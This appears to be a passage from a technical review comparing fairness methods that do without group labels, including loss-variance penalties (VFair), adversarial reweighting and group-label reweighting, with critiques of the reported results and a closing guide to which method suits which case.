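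The random splits also produced a result against VFair. On COMPAS with 20 groups, its average rank for the worst group's error was 2.91 out of 3, so it nearly always came last. That is hard to reconcile with its first place for both the average error and the gap. Another entry in the same table must be wrong, because the three models' average ranks for overall error on Law School with four groups are 2.7, 2.3 and 2.7, which add up to 7.7 instead of 6.

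The comparison also depends on the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which keeps the one whose average training loss is closest to ERM's. A developer can follow this rule without any group records, and it prevents VFair from winning by sacrificing average loss. But it partly guarantees the "harmless" result, and it disadvantages methods that deliberately accept a higher average loss to help the worst-served. The tests therefore show what VFair can do near ERM's average loss, but they give little evidence about whether another method would work better for a developer willing to accept a higher one.

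DRO did very badly in these experiments, but there is reason to be cautious about that result. In regression it collapsed to predicting about 0.5 on Law School and COMPAS. Its classification results on COMPAS cannot be right. They repeat the averages from the regression table, and they show a higher accuracy for the worst group (25.05%) than overall (24.97%), which is impossible because the worst group can't be more accurate than the population as a whole.

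VFair's loss variance on Law School is 0.063 in the main classification table but 0.194 in a table that compares different penalties, although the overall accuracy is 85.4% in both. With the higher figure, the reduction in variance would be 48% instead of 83%. The conclusion about accuracy is the same either way, but anyone who quotes the reduction should give both figures.

### Later tests

A later experiment tested variance penalties on an easier task, in which the groups were known. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, studied federated learning and treated each client as a group. They divided four image datasets among 50 or 100 simulated clients and varied how much the clients' data differed. One method penalised the variance of the clients' average losses. Another, which they proposed, penalised the variance of the clients' gradients, to make the model updates from different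 clients more similar.

The table shows the variance of test accuracy across clients, so a lower figure means more equal accuracy. The three figures in each cell go from the most to the least varied clients. Both penalties are the versions that need less communication.

| Dataset | No penalty | Loss-variance penalty | Gradient-variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88, 0.96, 0.92 | 0.81, 0.88, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.91, 0.86 |
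| Tiny ImageNet | 0.47, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.49, 0.53, 0.46 | 0.52, 0.56, 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.16, 1.50, 0.75 | 1.14, 1.51, 0.74 | 0.73, 1.11, 0.62 |
| MNIST | 0.07, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.05 |

The loss-variance penalty barely changed the variance on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the variance by 8% to 12%, but these differences are about as large as their standard errors. Average accuracy changed by less than one point in every case. The gradient-variance penalty did better, reducing the variance on CIFAR-10 by 17% to 37% and raising average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by two to four points.

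Kharaghani and colleagues conclude that variance-based methods generally improve on the baselines, but most of the improvement comes from the gradient-variance penalty. Their results for the loss-variance penalty are discouraging because averaging within clients had already removed much of the noise that hampers a penalty on individual losses. These results may reflect the fact that they trained on losses but judged the result by accuracy, as in the VFair classification tests. They also don't report the worst-served client's accuracy, and they chose the settings using each client's validation accuracy, which a developer without group records couldn't do.

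As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of VFair by another team, and no published test of a penalty on per-example loss variance in a language model. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest work on language models. It presents a method meant to reduce bias when a developer adapts a language model to a particular task, without needing labels for attributes such as age or race. Although its title mentions low variance, the paper doesn't test whether making the losses more equal helps the worst-served group. The evidence for penalising the variance of individual losses still comes from logistic regression, networks with two small hidden layers, and ResNet-18, a fairly small image network.

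## Choosing between a variance penalty and methods that look for groups

A variance penalty gives more weight to every example with an above-average loss, whether or not those examples have anything in common. Its guarantee therefore covers every group, with a looser limit for smaller ones, but it also gives more weight to examples whose loss is high because of chance or a wrong label. The main alternatives assume that the people a model serves badly resemble one another in some way that training can detect and concentrate on. If that assumption is wrong, these methods may not help a badly served group, and may even harm it.

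### A second model that searches for high losses

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train two models in alternation. One model, the learner, does the task. The other, the adversary, receives each example's features and correct answer, and outputs a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1. Example $i$ then has the weight

$$w_i = 1 + \frac{f_i}{\bar f} ,$$

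where $\bar f$ is the average output. One step adjusts the adversary to raise the weighted loss, and the next adjusts the learner to lower it. No weight is below 1 and the average weight is 2, so every example continues to count.

Suppose 5% of the people in a dataset have a loss of 0.9. A variance penalty gives them the same weight whether they all live in one district or are scattered at random. If the data include addresses, an adversary that uses a simple rule can single out the district but not the scattered people. Lahoti and colleagues call groups that such a rule can pick out computationally identifiable. A more flexible adversary can find narrower groups, but it can also fit outliers. A linear adversary worked best on the three small datasets that Lahoti and colleagues used.

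They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. To test whether groups were identifiable, they trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the features and the correct answer.

| Dataset | Lowest group AUC, ERM → ARL | AUC of the smallest group, ERM → ARL | Accuracy of predicting race and sex |
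|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 → 0.881 | 0.875 → 0.942 | 0.90 and 0.84 |
| Law School | 0.790 → 0.798 | 0.824 → 0.832 | 0.94 and 0.58 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 → 0.658 | 0.774 → 0.785 | 0.61 and 0.78 |

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) helped the worst group on Adult and Law School but not on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has noisy labels and groups that are hard to identify. The last column is only a rough guide, because always guessing the larger group also scores well when group sizes are very unequal.

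Much of ARL's gain on Adult may have come from balancing the labels rather than finding groups. Only 23% of the examples are positive, and ARL gave high weights even to positive examples that the learner already classified correctly. Weighting each example by the inverse frequency of its recorded group gave the smallest group an AUC of 0.883. Weighting by the inverse frequency of each combination of group and label raised it to 0.932, close to ARL's 0.942. A developer who tries ARL should therefore also compare it with ERM on data with balanced labels.

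ARL tolerates random label errors somewhat better than DRO, presumably because a simple rule can't pick out the mislabeled examples. In a test on the Adult dataset, the two methods did about equally well until the share of wrong labels passed 20%, the minimum group size the researchers had set for DRO. DRO's performance then dropped substantially. ARL also got worse as the noise increased.

Wang and colleagues compared ARL with VFair in five regression and four classification tests, and VFair had the better average result for the worst group in all nine. The difference was clearest in regression on Law School, where the worst group's squared error was 0.191 with VFair and 0.197 with ARL. In classification on Adult, Law School and COMPAS, VFair's lead in worst-group accuracy was at most 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. ARL hardly differed from ERM in these three tests. Wang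 and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay the same when a model's ranking improves, and kept each method's average loss close to ERM's. Both choices could hide the kind of gain that Lahoti and colleagues found. ARL and VFair took about the same time to train.

### Groups inferred from mistakes and clusters

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly with ERM, gives extra weight to the examples it misclassifies, and trains again. The method relies on early mistakes falling mostly on minority groups. That is plausible for the Waterbirds images, where the background misleads the network only for the minority groups. But JTT can also give extra weight to mislabelled examples, and its rule for choosing examples needs changing for regression, where no prediction is simply right or wrong.

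GEORGE clusters examples by their representations in a trained network, then trains a model to minimize the average loss on the worst cluster. It can work only if the network represents the hidden groups differently.

*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) combines clustering with new training data. It clusters texts by meaning and by the current model's predictions, then looks for labels that are rarer in a cluster than in the whole dataset. For each of these labels, it selects the cluster's highest-loss examples and has a language model write variations on them. It adds the variations to the training data and repeats the process over eight rounds of training. The method uses no group labels, even to choose the final model.

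The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on three text classification tasks, first with the language model DeBERTa and then with ModernBERT. The groups are the disasters in HumAID, the companies in WWW2015 and the communities targeted by posts in HateXplain. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently. It is the method here closest to a variance penalty, because it depends only on individual examples.

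| Method | HumAID | WWW2015 | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 69.5, 68.7 | 78.4, 78.2 | 54.3, 54.8 |
| JTT | 68.7, 70.2 | 79.4, 77.1 | 52.0, 53.9 |
| GEORGE | 70.4, 68.7 | 78.8, 77.7 | 56.4, 53.2 |
| Group DRO with recorded groups | 71.5, 69.5 | 76.7, 77.8 | 54.9, 52.9 |
| AIA² | 71.8, 69.5 | 80.9, 78.2 | 57.7, 54.8 |

With DeBERTa, AIA² beat focal loss by 2.3 to 3.4 points. With ModernBERT, it led by 0.8 points on one dataset and tied on the other two. The case for looking for groups therefore depends heavily on the starting model. But AIA² had the best worst-group score with both models on two further datasets, where the task was to find names in text.

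The clusters need not match the recorded groups to be useful. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.64 on HumAID but only 0.27 on one of the name-finding datasets, and AIA² improved the worst group's score on both. However, using random clusters on WWW2015 lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.9 points, while copying the selected examples instead of rewriting them lowered it by 2.0. Because the method selects high-loss examples, it may also increase the number of mislabeled ones.

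Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, try to make ARL less sensitive to outliers. They link each example to others that would change the model's last layer in a similar way, and calculate its weight partly from those neighbours, so a single outlier is less likely to get a large weight. On COMPAS, the worst group's AUC rose from 0.411 with ERM to 0.443 with ARL and 0.449 with their method. All three figures are below 0.5, so the models ranked members of that group worse than chance. Overall AUC fell from 0.643 with ERM to 0.562 with ARL and 0.572 with their method, whereas Lahoti and colleagues had found almost no drop in overall performance with ARL on the same dataset. Luo and colleagues used the worst group's validation results to decide when to stop training, which may have favoured models with lower overall performance.

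They also flipped 10% of the labels and found that their method's results declined more slowly than those of other fairness methods, some of which fell below ERM. But they counted the flipped labels as correct in the evaluation, so the results don't measure how well the models predicted the true labels.

### A separate model for each learned group

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train one model to sort people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. Each group's classifier should be at least as accurate for that group as a single shared classifier or any other group's classifier.

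Classifiers with two learned groups had higher overall accuracy than a shared classifier on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. On German credit, their accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 70.7% for the shared classifier and 65.9% for separate classifiers for men and women. Splitting 1,000 people by sex leaves little data for each classifier, and sex may not be the division that matters for predicting credit risk.

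The gain may not come from fairness, though. The shared classifier was a logistic regression, and the new method is more flexible because it adds a small neural network to sort people. The researchers also describe only training and test sets, with no separate data for choosing settings, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

"Without harm" refers to the learned groups, so a demographic group within one can still be harmed. Suppose a learned group has 900 members of an ethnic majority and 100 of a minority. The learned group's own classifier corrects 60 errors for the majority and makes 30 new ones for the minority. Accuracy in the learned group rises by 3 points, which satisfies the condition, but the minority's accuracy falls by 30 points. The upper bound from the loss variance covers the minority regardless of which learned groups its members belong to.

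### What group records buy

Wang and colleagues also compared VFair with minimax Pareto fairness (MMPF), which uses recorded group membership to minimize the highest group loss without needlessly harming other groups. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The best group's accuracy is the worst group's plus the reported gap.

| Dataset | Method | Overall | Worst group | Best group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
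| Adult | VFair | 84.74 | 80.36 | 96.07 | 15.71 |
| Adult | MMPF | 85.33 | 81.23 | 94.01 | 12.78 |
| Law School | VFair | 85.40 | 75.25 | 86.25 | 11.00 |
| Law School | MMPF | 82.72 | 74.70 | 84.62 | 9.92 |
| COMPAS | VFair | 66.80 | 63.86 | 70.11 | 6.25 |
| COMPAS | MMPF | 66.39 | 63.91 | 66.06 | 2.15 |

Knowing the groups narrowed the gap on every dataset, most of all on COMPAS. But the worst group there gained only 0.05 points, and almost all of the narrowing came from lower accuracy in the best group. On Law School, both the worst and the best group had lower accuracy with MMPF than with VFair. The worst group clearly gained only on Adult, by 0.87 points, and overall accuracy rose there as well. So knowing the groups helped equalize accuracy but did much less to improve it for the worst group.

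The COMPAS figures for MMPF can't all be correct, because overall accuracy is higher than the best group's accuracy. If the overall and worst-group figures are right, the gap between the best and worst groups is at least 2.48 points, which is still far below VFair's.

Records of group membership don't help if the method uses them badly. When Wang and colleagues simply penalised the minority group's losses, worst-group accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower than with VFair.

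Records can buy much more when the errors come from a misleading cue or from very unequal group sizes. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, compared methods on four image and text datasets. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI contain misleading cues. CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, has no obvious one, but its groups differ greatly in size. Most of the methods need group labels only for the validation data, which developers normally use to choose settings:

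- SSA trains a model on the validation data to predict group membership, and uses it to label the training data.
- DFR keeps a network trained with ERM but retrains its last layer on validation data with equal numbers from each group.
- Group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), their own method, also retrains only the last layer. It uses half of the validation data to estimate how giving each training example more weight would change each group's loss, and raises the weights of examples that help the groups with high losses. The other half is for choosing the model.

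SELF needs no group labels. It retrains the last layer on examples where two models disagree. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| SELF | None | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 | – |
| JTT | Choosing settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| SSA | Validation data, also for training | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
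| DFR | Validation data, also for training | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| GSR | Validation data, also for training | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | All training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |

With only a few group labels, GSR did about as well as group DRO did with labels for every example. GSR averaged 82.5% over the four datasets, compared with 82.0% for group DRO and 60.8% for ERM, but it lowered overall accuracy. The gains are probably larger on the three datasets with misleading cues than on COMPAS because a network can learn to ignore the cue, whereas reoffending is hard to predict for anyone. SELF's results on Waterbirds and CelebA show that some of this improvement is possible without group labels. Qiao and colleagues did not test a variance penalty.

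A clean sample with group labels also helps a developer distinguish between wrong labels and neglected people, which can't be done from the losses alone. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data they were reweighting, GSR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly. Almost all the mislabelled minority examples got weights close to zero, because giving them more weight did not help any group in the clean sample.

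### Hidden uses of group labels

A method can leave group labels out of training and still depend on them. JTT uses them to choose its settings, and Luo and colleagues use them to decide when to stop. A developer without group labels can't expect to match the published results of either method. If labelled validation data is available, the developer can probably make better use of it with DFR or GSR, which both beat JTT on all four datasets.

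Lahoti and colleagues chose ARL's settings by overall AUC, and VFair's checkpoint rule uses only the average training loss. A developer with no group records can therefore use either method, but cannot tell from either one whether a particular group has benefited.

### Training on the wrong groups

Even accurate group records can divide the data by the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts with a real chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help, and later work found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were present in different proportions of men and women.

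They recreated this kind of problem in four image and text datasets. In the training data, an attribute such as a pacemaker matched the label for 95% of one group and 80% of the other, but in the test data it was unrelated to the label. They then trained 306 models using different ways of dividing the same data into groups.

When group DRO and balanced sampling used the two groups with the visible gap, the worse-served group's average accuracy across the two methods went from 70.5% to 69.4%. Using random groups gave 69.3%. Using groups defined by the misleading attribute and the label raised the worse-served group's accuracy to 77.9% and halved the gap. Rebalancing the two visible groups can't remove the misleading pattern because most examples in both groups follow it.

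Errors in the group labels mattered less than choosing the wrong kind of group. With noise in half of the attribute and outcome labels, accuracy was 74.1%, still higher than ERM's. JTT's success also depended on which groups the researchers used to choose the model.

A developer who wants to close a gap between men and women needs records of sex to measure the gap, but may need to divide the data differently to close it. A variance penalty doesn't require the developer to choose a division, but it can't target a known cause of the gap, such as pacemakers.

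### Which method suits which case

No published study compares all these methods on the same tasks, so the table below is a judgement based on separate experiments. "A sample" means that the developer can record membership for some people, such as those in the validation data. The 10% threshold is approximate and depends on how much the losses vary.

| Membership data | Task | Label noise | Smallest group that matters | Favoured approach |
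|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Either | Low | Enough members to estimate its loss | Group DRO or MMPF, after checking what causes the gap |
| A sample | Classification | Low, or high if the sample's own labels are clean | Well represented in the sample | DFR or GSR |
| A sample | Regression | Low | About 10% | VFair, with the sample used to choose settings and measure gaps |
| None | Regression | Low | About 10% | VFair |
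| None | Regression | High | Clearly larger than the share of wrong labels | Correct labels where possible, then DRO with trimming |
| None | Classification where the predicted probability affects people | Low | About 10% | VFair, compared with a less confident ERM model |
| None | Classification where only the decision matters | Low | Any group that the features reveal | ARL or SELF, compared with ERM on balanced labels |
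| None | Classification where only the decision matters | High | Any | ERM, with effort spent on correcting labels |
| None | Either | Any | 1% or less | Collect membership data for a sample before choosing a method |
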